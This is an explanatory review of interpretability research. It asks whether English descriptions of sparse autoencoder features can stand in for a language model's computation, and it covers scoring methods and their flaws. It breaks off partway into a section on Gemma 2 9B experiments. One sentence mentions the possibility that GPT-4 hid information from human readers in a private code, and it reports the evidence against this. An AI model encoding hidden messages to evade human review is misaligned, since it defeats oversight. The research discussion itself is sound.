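# Can text descriptions of sparse autoencoder features give a fully readable account of a language model's computation?

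## What a readable account would consist of

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for every word or so of text. The SAE rewrites each list as a handful of active "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA letters. A second language model can read the passages that activate a feature and write a short English description of it. If every description were good enough, a person could follow the model's computation by reading the descriptions of the features active at each step. Since 2023, researchers have tested how close the descriptions come to this, mostly by having a language model predict the activity from the descriptions and comparing its predictions with the actual activity.

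The wish for such an account is older than the SAEs that researchers now train on language models. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, reported an idea of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah called it "microscope AI". People would train a network on a lot of data and then, instead of letting it act or answer questions, open it up, find out what it had learned and use that knowledge themselves. His contrast was between Google Translate and an interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate. He pictured the work as compilation in reverse, from a network back to code that might be as long as the Linux kernel but would be faithful to the network and understandable to a person. He also thought microscopes unlikely to compete with AI agents. (The post gives Hubinger's interpretation of these views, as Hubinger warns at the top.)

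In 2021 Beth Barnes described a related scheme called imitative generalisation, based on a proposal by Paul Christiano. Whereas microscope AI interprets a network after it has been trained, imitative generalisation searches directly for something people can read, perhaps a text or an annotated network, that they find plausible and that also lets them predict the training data. In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of dog photographs stands on snow, so a network whose snow detector is wrongly annotated as a husky detector still fits the photographs perfectly. Barnes hoped people would notice that the supposed husky detector made no use of ears or fur. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replace part of a small language model with English descriptions, and they place their experiment in this line of ideas.

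### Tokens, vectors and neurons

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it updates that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next token from it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

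$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}};\ \text{vectors of the tokens so far})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads, one for each $h$, bring in information from other tokens. The feedforward layer, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. (In the Pythia models, which Paulo and Belrose use, the two run in parallel on the same input.) Both only add to the vector, so its value at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The additive layout is convenient for experiments because a researcher can replace what one layer adds and leave the rest of the model running as before.

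Each neuron in the feedforward layer takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector and produces one number. Many neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron, in a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few concepts are present on any one token.

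Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has several meanings, though. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training favors the second arrangement, so the neuron ends up with two meanings although nothing is in superposition. Because of results like this, Bricken and colleagues gave up on training models whose neurons each have one meaning, and turned to decomposing the vectors of ordinary models after training.

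### Features

An SAE does the decomposing. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, train at OpenAI, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

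Each entry of $z$ is the activation value of one feature. TopK makes the code sparse by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ plus a weighted sum of $k$ directions. Training adjusts the matrices to make the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ small. Bricken and colleagues set negative entries to zero instead of using TopK, and penalized the total activation during training, which had the side effect of shrinking every activation value towards zero.

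The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 features for 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

The training objective does not measure whether features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each, but would be of no interest. People found by inspecting real features that they are often recognisable.

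A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. It takes the feedforward layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer, whereas an SAE only re-expresses a vector that the model has already computed. Paulo and Belrose use the form

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The middle term is a "skip connection", a plain matrix that carries part of the input straight to the output. It improves the approximation without making the features less interpretable. But because it bypasses the features, no feature description covers it.

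### Text in place of the encoder

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method of predicting activations from a description in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used it to score descriptions of neurons. A few months later, Bricken and colleagues suggested replacing the actual activations with the predicted ones, but did not try it. The simulator, the language model that makes the predictions, would have to run once for every feature at every token. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token text.

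EleutherAI, a non-profit research group to which Paulo and Belrose belong, later took up the idea in a blog post. Its stated goal was to "rewrite" the entire model in terms of interpretable features and the operations on them, which would be possible if the substitution worked for every layer.

1. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a one-sentence description. This happens once per feature.
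2. For a new token, the simulator reads one description and the surrounding passage and predicts how strongly that feature fires. Paulo and Belrose ask for a number from zero to ten and average over the probabilities that the simulator gives to each answer.
3. After the simulator has done this for every feature, the researchers rescale the predictions and keep the $k$ largest.
4. The ordinary decoder turns the predicted values into a vector.
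5. That vector goes into the model in place of the original one, the remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers compare the next-token predictions with those of the untouched model.

This invented example of the steps uses the passage "Please don't stop", the token "stop", activation vectors of three numbers, and an SAE with five features, $k = 2$ and $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$. The first feature is based on one that Gao and colleagues discuss.

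| | Description | Direction | True value | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the word "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | polite requests in business letters | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | places where buses or trains halt | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | lines from song lyrics | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | court orders to cease an activity | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |

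Suppose the model's actual vector is (4.1, 1.9, 0.2). The encoder finds features 1 and 2, and the decoder returns (4, 2, 0), with a squared error of 0.06. The simulator gets feature 1 roughly right. It misses feature 2, which fires on any polite request, because whoever wrote the description had only seen letters. It also switches on feature 4, because "don't stop" sounds like a song lyric. The decoder now returns (3, 1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 3.66, about sixty times as large.

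### Measuring the damage

Some measures are calculated over the list of features. Recall, which many papers call sensitivity, is the share of truly active features that the simulator marks as active, here one of two. Specificity is the share of truly silent features that it marks as silent, here two of three. Precision is the share of features marked as active that are truly active, here one of two. The three numbers are similar in this five-feature example, but in a real dictionary nearly every feature is silent on any given token, so specificity can be very high even when precision is very low.

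In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI treats a feature's description as a classifier for text. A description of feature 1 that consisted only of "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, with high recall but low precision. One that included "don't" but left out other negations would be too narrow, with high precision but low recall. Both would correctly classify "Please don't stop", but the first would fail on a passage about a bus stop and the second on one containing "won't stop".

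Other measures look at what the altered vector does to the model's output. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the two models' whole sets of probabilities and ignores which token came next:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P$ is the original model's distribution and $Q$ is the altered model's. Suppose that after "Please don't stop", the original model gives "now" a probability of 0.8 and "talking" 0.2, while the altered model gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.19 nats. If the text continues with "now", the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.69. If it continues with "talking", the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69, so the altered model scores better than the original. Over many tokens these chance effects average out, but on a single token only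 the KL divergence reliably shows that the distribution has changed.

A rise in loss has to be judged against a baseline, commonly zero ablation, which replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros. This baseline is fair for a feedforward layer because it removes only what that layer adds. A rewrite that does no better contributes nothing, and Paulo and Belrose's rewritten layer did only about as well as zero ablation. For the residual stream, zero ablation is far too easy to beat because it wipes out everything the model has computed up to that point. Gao and colleagues report that their GPT-4 SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They reasonably prefer the second measure.

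### Labels and substitutes

People use feature descriptions either as labels or as a substitute for the encoder. When the descriptions are labels, the encoder computes which features are active from the model's own vector, and the text describes what each feature is about. A wrong label misleads the reader but doesn't change the activation values. When the descriptions replace the encoder, as in the procedure above, the activation values have to come from the text, so only this use tests whether the text carries the information.

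The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues examined shows that a very good label can still fail to predict many of a feature's activations. "Arabic script" fits the feature well, since Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises to 98% when the feature fires strongly but falls to 25% when it barely fires, so a simulator using this description would miss most of the weak activations. It would also predict activations on some Arabic text where the feature does not fire. In the random samples, the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script feature fired there instead. This was one of the easy cases, which the researchers picked because a simple rule could stand in for the description.

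*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes a related distinction between two claims a description might make, that the neuron fires on all and only the inputs that refer to some concept, and that the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. A description can substitute for the neuron only if the first claim holds. This is a demanding standard because it requires both perfect recall ("all") and perfect precision ("only"), and a label can be useful even if it falls well short of it.

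The substitution test measures the description and the simulator together, so a bad result does not show which one failed. The description may be good and the simulator too weak to apply it correctly. A good result does not fully prove that a human reader could do the same, because a strong simulator may fill the gaps in a vague description with what it has learned about language.

### Three conditions for a full account

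An account of a model in terms of text descriptions of its features would have to meet three conditions to be complete.

The features would have to capture what the layer does, because no description can restore what the SAE or transcoder drops. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the 4,096 features they studied most closely recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the feedforward layer provides, and their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They advise strong caution about such percentages because they expect a long tail in which each further gain needs more and more features. The GPT-4 figure of 10% of the compute suggests that the features in this tail matter.

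The descriptions would then have to predict the feature activations. EleutherAI splits this into three tasks: identifying the active features, keeping the inactive ones at zero, and getting the activation values right. Errors in these predictions add to the SAE's own errors. In the toy example, even a perfect simulator would have recovered only (4, 2, 0), which is not quite the model's actual vector.

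A readable account would also have to show how the features act on one another. Bricken and colleagues set a similar requirement, that a feature's effects on later layers be interpretable and fit the description of when it fires. A reader given only a list of active features at each layer might see that "polite request" was on in layer three and "expects agreement" in layer five, but would have to guess how the two were connected.

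Transcoders make part of that connection legible. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the contribution of feature $i$ in an earlier layer to feature $i'$ in a later one, on the same token, is a product of two terms:

$$z_i \times \left(d_i \cdot e_{i'}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation value on this input, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $e_{i'}$ is the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. If the five toy features belonged to a transcoder and a later feature had the encoder vector (0.5, 0.25, 0), feature 1 would contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the later feature, and feature 2 would contribute 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

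The connection between SAE features on either side of a feedforward layer can't be split this way, because it runs through the layer's original neurons and changes with the input. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature in one sentence. They couldn't tell from that sentence whether the Polish feature always does this, or whether a feature for English surnames would do the same.

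The formula covers direct effects on a single token. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and for these effects Dunefsky and colleagues multiply by the attention score, which measures how heavily a head draws on a given token and is computed separately for each input. Their method takes this score as given, so it can show that a head carried "polite request" from "Please" to "stop", but not why the head drew on "Please".

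The account's length is another difficulty. Paulo and Belrose allow 32 active features per token in the one layer they rewrite. Their model, Pythia 160M, is tiny by current standards and has twelve layers. At 32 features per layer, a reader would face 384 descriptions for each token and nearly 25,000 for a 64-token passage, not counting any explanation of how the features interact.

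## How descriptions are written and scored, from GPT-2 neurons to SAE features

A language model writes the descriptions, so researchers need a way to check them. Most current checks derive from an experiment OpenAI published in May 2023, which used neurons rather than SAE features.

### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

Bills and colleagues set out to describe all 307,200 feedforward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw a few passages on which the neuron fired strongly, with the activation value of every token, and wrote a short description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that it saw five passages of 64 tokens each. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports that more passages hardly changed the scores and that passages with weaker activations lowered them. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, predicting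 the activations on new text as whole numbers from 0 to 10.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values $\hat{a}_t$ and the true values $a_t$, over all the tokens $t$ in the scoring passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 when the predictions, plotted against the true values, fall on a rising straight line, and near 0 when the two have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them does not change $r$. A simulator can therefore score well by getting the pattern right, even if every value is too high.

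Neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample of scoring passages may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore mixed five passages on which the neuron fired most strongly with five random ones, a design later papers call "top-and-random".

Even with this help the scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports an average of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. Bills and colleagues found over 1,000 neurons scoring at least 0.8, well under 1% of the total, and judged most of them not very interesting. Descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low. This suggests the neurons were a large part of the problem, since a polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short description.

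In the same project, the OpenAI team also looked for combinations of neurons that would be easier to describe, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. The team started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to better fit GPT-4's simulated activations, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This gap probably overstates the improvement, because the procedure optimised the same score used to judge it, and it does not show that the new directions matter to the model. But the experiment does show that GPT-4 could write and apply a good description when given something describable.

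OpenAI also considered whether GPT-4 was passing information to itself in a code that human readers would miss. People preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, which counts against this.

### Putting the simulated values into the model

Correlation was a cheap stand-in for a test closer to the substitution described earlier. In ablation scoring, the researcher overwrites one neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and looks at how far the next-token probabilities move. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

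$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the unmodified model's output probabilities on text $x$. Neuron $n$ takes the simulated values $s(x)$ in the numerator and its average activation $\mu$ on every token in the denominator. Using $\mu$ requires no description. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, averaged over token positions. A score of 1 means the simulation is perfect, and a score of 0 means it changes the output probabilities as much as using $\mu$ does. Because the test takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues used it mainly to check that correlation was a reasonable proxy.

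For small disturbances, the ablation score should be roughly $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the predicted and true values. If the researcher rescales the predictions with the best linear fit, the remaining squared error is $1 - r^2$ of the neuron's variance. Replacing the neuron with its mean leaves all of the variance as error, and the divergence grows roughly in proportion to the squared error. A correlation of 0.8 would then give a score of about 0.64, and the average correlation of 0.15 would give about 0.02.

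*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found a clear quadratic relationship of this kind in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Earlier description methods averaged ablation scores of at most 0.02, and the paper's own best method reached only 0.07. The paper also cites OpenAI's result that most GPT-2 descriptions scored very close to 0 on random text. Ablation scoring is also a lenient test because it replaces one neuron and leaves the rest of the model correct. A rewrite of a whole layer would have to work despite errors in many features at once.

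### Testing the best descriptions on new text

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron descriptions on text chosen to expose errors. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in the released data whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put each one in a sentence to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description.

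Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. The neurons did not activate on about a third of the phrases that should have activated them, and half of their actual activations were on text that the descriptions did not cover. The descriptions did carry some information, since their F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.56, against zero for random pairings of neurons and descriptions. Within this group, though, a higher score from GPT-4 did not mean a better description, as the correlation between the GPT-4 score and F1 was −0.1. All 300 GPT-4 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which makes a strong correlation less likely, but within that range a score of 0.95 was no better evidence of a good description than a score of 0.8.

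The individual errors are odd. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday, but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

Huang and colleagues explain how a description with such errors can still score high. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. The description would therefore get a perfect score 99.5% of the time, although half of what it predicts is false.

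In their other test, they checked whether a neuron has the causal role its description implies. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", recorded a neuron's value, and inserted that value while the model processed "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carried the year, the model should now answer 2001. They used several similar tasks, including unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities. For each task, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the relevant concept, then swapped the values of a growing share of the neurons, starting from the top.

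On most tasks, neurons chosen this way had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. The neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by a simple statistic, how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens, did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% by that statistic accounted for 80% of the effect. So first-layer neurons did carry usable information about the concepts, spread over hundreds of units, and GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to which ones. (In none of the tasks did swapping a single neuron change the model's behavior.)

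Some of the trouble comes from the ambiguity of English. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is vague in the same way as "mentions of pizza and related food items". That description could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear what a simulator should predict for a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better. It would remove the ambiguity, but people would need training to read the descriptions.

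### Why correlation favours broad descriptions

Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad. EleutherAI later explained why simulation scoring can give such descriptions high scores, using the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Given only the description "the word 'stop'", a simulator would predict that the feature fires on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

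Suppose the feature's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and the scoring set has ten passages of 64 tokens. Each of the five top passages contains one "stop" on which the feature fires, after "don't" in three passages and after "won't" in two. The five random passages don't contain the word. In a much larger body of ordinary text, the feature fires on 60 uses of "stop" after "don't" and 40 after "won't", but not on the 900 other uses of the word, such as in "bus stop".

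| Description | Correlation on the scoring set | Precision in ordinary text | Recall in ordinary text | Correlation in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 1.00 | 10% | 100% | 0.32 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.77 | 100% | 60% | 0.77 |

The broad description scores higher because the scoring set has almost no near misses, texts where it would predict an activation that doesn't occur. In ordinary text, where a substitute for the encoder has to work, nine out of ten activations predicted from the broad description are false. The same correlation formula ranks the two descriptions correctly on representative text, so the bias comes from the scoring set and not the formula.

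### The EleutherAI pipeline for SAE features

The compute needed for simulation became a pressing problem with SAEs, because one SAE can have more features than GPT-2 XL has neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that needs less compute, which EleutherAI first released in July 2024. It tests only how well each description predicts whether the feature fires, not how strongly. They argue that a feature is inactive so much of the time that knowing when it fires captures most of its variance.

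The researchers ran Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded which features fired. For each feature, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote a description from 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. With passages this short, the pipeline is unlikely to describe features that depend on a longer stretch of text. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features, before scoring.

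The description depends heavily on which 40 passages the writer sees. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 only the passages with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling activating passages at random and with sorting them by activation strength into ten equal groups, or deciles, and taking the same number from each.

Descriptions written from wider samples of passages scored slightly better on the whole than those written from the top passages alone. The median score on fuzzing, one of two tests explained below, was 0.77 for decile sampling and 0.73 for the top passages. One feature of Gemma, for example, responds to "buffer", but also to "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the top passages, Llama described buffers as things that separate or protect, and the description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, the other test. Given a random sample, it included the other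 words, and the description scored 0.95 and 0.93. But a wider sample can also make the pattern harder to find. For a feature that responds to food and leftovers, the random sample led to a rambling description about prepositions, articles and possession that scored barely above chance, while the description from the top passages scored 0.89 on both tests.

In detection scoring, a language model is given the description and five passages in random order, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the description refers to the marked tokens. The paper's example is a description about positions in American football. The right answer is yes when "tight end" is marked, and no when "about" and "men" are marked in a sentence on line coaches. Each feature is tested on 100 activating passages,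 ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones, so guessing scores about 0.5.

The median scores below are for an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B. The simulation scores are correlations. Those scores and all the scores for human descriptions cover 100 features.

| Who wrote the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
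| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| A human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The descriptions carry information, and SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. When Paulo and colleagues made Gemma's neurons sparse by counting only the 32 most active ones on each token, the neurons scored 0.62 on fuzzing and 0.59 on detection. An SAE with random weights scored 0.55 and 0.54. Still, a median of about 0.75 means the scorer misjudges about one passage in four on a test where half the passages are positive.

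The human descriptions are no better than Llama's on the two yes-or-no tests but noticeably better on simulation. This is weak evidence because it covers only 100 features, though it may mean the easier tests miss some of what makes a description useful to a simulator.

Detection and fuzzing can still give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Most features fire in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random non-activating passage will rarely contain the word "stop", and the broad description is rarely tested against one that does. EleutherAI recognised this in the original post and tried taking harder non-activating examples from features with similar decoder directions, but reported the results only in an appendix. Paulo and colleagues note that a significant fraction of current descriptions are not specific enough to distinguish such neighbouring features. EleutherAI also had a model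 write new text from each description, and for many descriptions the resulting sentences didn't activate the feature.

### Recognising a feature without words

All of these scores depend on both the quality of the feature and the quality of its description. A low score may mean that the feature is incoherent, or that it is coherent but poorly described. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the description to separate the two. A person or a language model sees five short passages with marked tokens. Four activate the feature, all from the same decile, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. The task is to find this intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

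Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves, on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time on the strongest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the features in much the same order (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.85). On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and of 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. Humans generally did better than Claude, which is some evidence against the worry that language models find patterns in features that people can't see.

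Human accuracy on this task had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection, so features that are easy to recognise also tend to get good descriptions. The correlations are imperfect, so there may be features that a person can recognise from examples but that the writer fails to put into words. Paulo and Belrose also question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a short phrase. If some interpretable features don't, a text account will leave them out.

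They also used the task to test whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. All five passages now activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If features were simply on or off and had one meaning each, the odd passage should have been impossible to identify except by chance. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest decile and the odd one from the weakest. When four came from the weakest decile and the odd one from the strongest, it did no better than chance, and often worse. The results rule out the simple on-or-off account, but they don't fit a clean scale of intensity either, because the model should then have found the odd passage in both setups.

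### Scoring without reading the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, raised the more basic doubt that a rule with no access to the description could have earned the stored scores. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions, keeps the results of past fuzzing runs. Chen examined 1,001 of these runs on 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The activating examples are 17-token windows cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. In the non-activating examples, a program placed the marks, nearly always somewhere other than the ninth token.

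Chen's rule is to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on activating and non-activating examples, is 0.979. Language models given the descriptions averaged 0.838. A rule that only counts the marks reaches 0.969, because non-activating examples have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for activating examples.

The runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code and infer which version of the code was used. If the program had instead placed the marks on non-activating examples uniformly at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. The counting rule does not depend on where those marks fall.

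Other pipelines have similar flaws. EleutherAI's current code marks the same position in every non-activating example, so a rule that uses only that position scores 0.978. The code also reuses its random seed, so the description writer has already seen 10 of a feature's 50 test examples.

In OpenAI's neuron data, the order of the passages is also a cue, because the released files list each neuron's five top passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else has an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it can't have used it, but the comparison shows how much credit the top-and-random design gives for picking out the right passages without finding the right tokens. *Autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 post that applied OpenAI's protocol to sparse features,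 had already reported a form of this in many of the directions it examined, which showed a high correlation over top and random fragments together but little or none within a single fragment.

The scorers did not necessarily use this shortcut. Chen looked for fuzzing examples in which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer and found only 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers mostly got these right, accepting 9 or 10 of the 11 activating examples that lacked the central mark and rejecting all five non-activating examples that had it. But their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule works well, so it is still unclear whether they used that cue.

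As a control, Chen took 49 of the features and cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random offsets, so the peak could fall anywhere in the window. Always predicting the peak at the best fixed position now gave a correlation of only 0.015. Jev, a commercial model built to choose among set answers, simulated activations with a correlation of 0.331 when it had the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. The corresponding correlations for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.194 and 0.019. The drop after shuffling is good evidence that the models were using the descriptions. Most of Jev's score came from ranking tokens within a window, which is the harder part.

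Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's short windows, so the usual data seem to inflate scores, though the two datasets also differ in length and in their mix of examples. Features ranked similarly on both, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. Comparisons between features or between SAEs may therefore be reliable even where the absolute scores are not. Chen tested only one scorer on 49 features from a single SAE, and does not claim to have shown that such comparisons are reliable.

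### From a score to a working substitute

If a description scores well, and much better than a shuffled one on the same examples, it contains some true information about when the feature fires. That is often enough for a label, but replacing the encoder requires much more. By the earlier calculation, even Jev's score of 0.331 on natural text corresponds to about 11% of a feature's variance, and that is after using the true values to rescale the predictions. Half of Chen's natural windows also contained an activation by design, a much larger share than in ordinary text.

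Fuzzing scores are even further from measuring what a substitute needs, because the scorer only has to judge whether marked tokens fit the description, while a simulator has to find the active tokens itself. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature for web addresses with query parameters, whose description scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer correctly accepts a marked web address but mostly fails to work out which pieces of the address activate the feature. Another feature fires on phrases such as "this is" in certain contexts, and its description is "Verbs that link a subject to additional information ...". The description scores 0.9 on fuzzing because the marked verbs fit it, but 0.43 on detection because it is too vague to distinguish those contexts from others with the same kind of verb. Newer description writers try to close such gaps, and later EleutherAI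 experiments directly measure how well a simulator can pick out the active features from text.

A low score can also mislead, because some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that promotes words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To score such features, they amplified each one while the model generated text, then checked whether that text made the description more predictable to another model. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. "Promotes words about reputation" may be an accurate label, but to predict the feature's activations from it, a simulator would first have to work out where the model was about to write about reputation, which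 is part of the computation the description was supposed to explain.

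## Recovering the active features and their values in Gemma 2 9B

EleutherAI tried the substitution on Gemma 2 9B and described the results in an undated blog post, *Partially rewriting an LLM in natural language*. The post was probably written between October 2024 and the end of January 2025, because the researchers call the description pipeline of Paulo and colleagues their most recent work. That paper first appeared in October 2024, and Paulo and Belrose published the follow-up on Pythia at the end of January 2025.

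The SAE works on the residual stream at layer 11 and has about 131,000 features, of which an average of 49 are active on each token. In a preliminary run, replacing its whole encoder with a simulator almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance. This didn't show what went wrong, so the researchers tested one part of the task at a time, using the true values for the rest. They treated Gemma's performance with the ordinary SAE inserted as the best achievable result, to exclude the damage caused by the SAE itself.

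### How many active features the model needs

The first experiment used no descriptions. The researchers ran Gemma on 100 sequences of 64 tokens, replaced the layer's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, and compared the next-token predictions with those of the untouched model. They then repeated the run keeping only some of each token's active features, either the strongest or a random selection.

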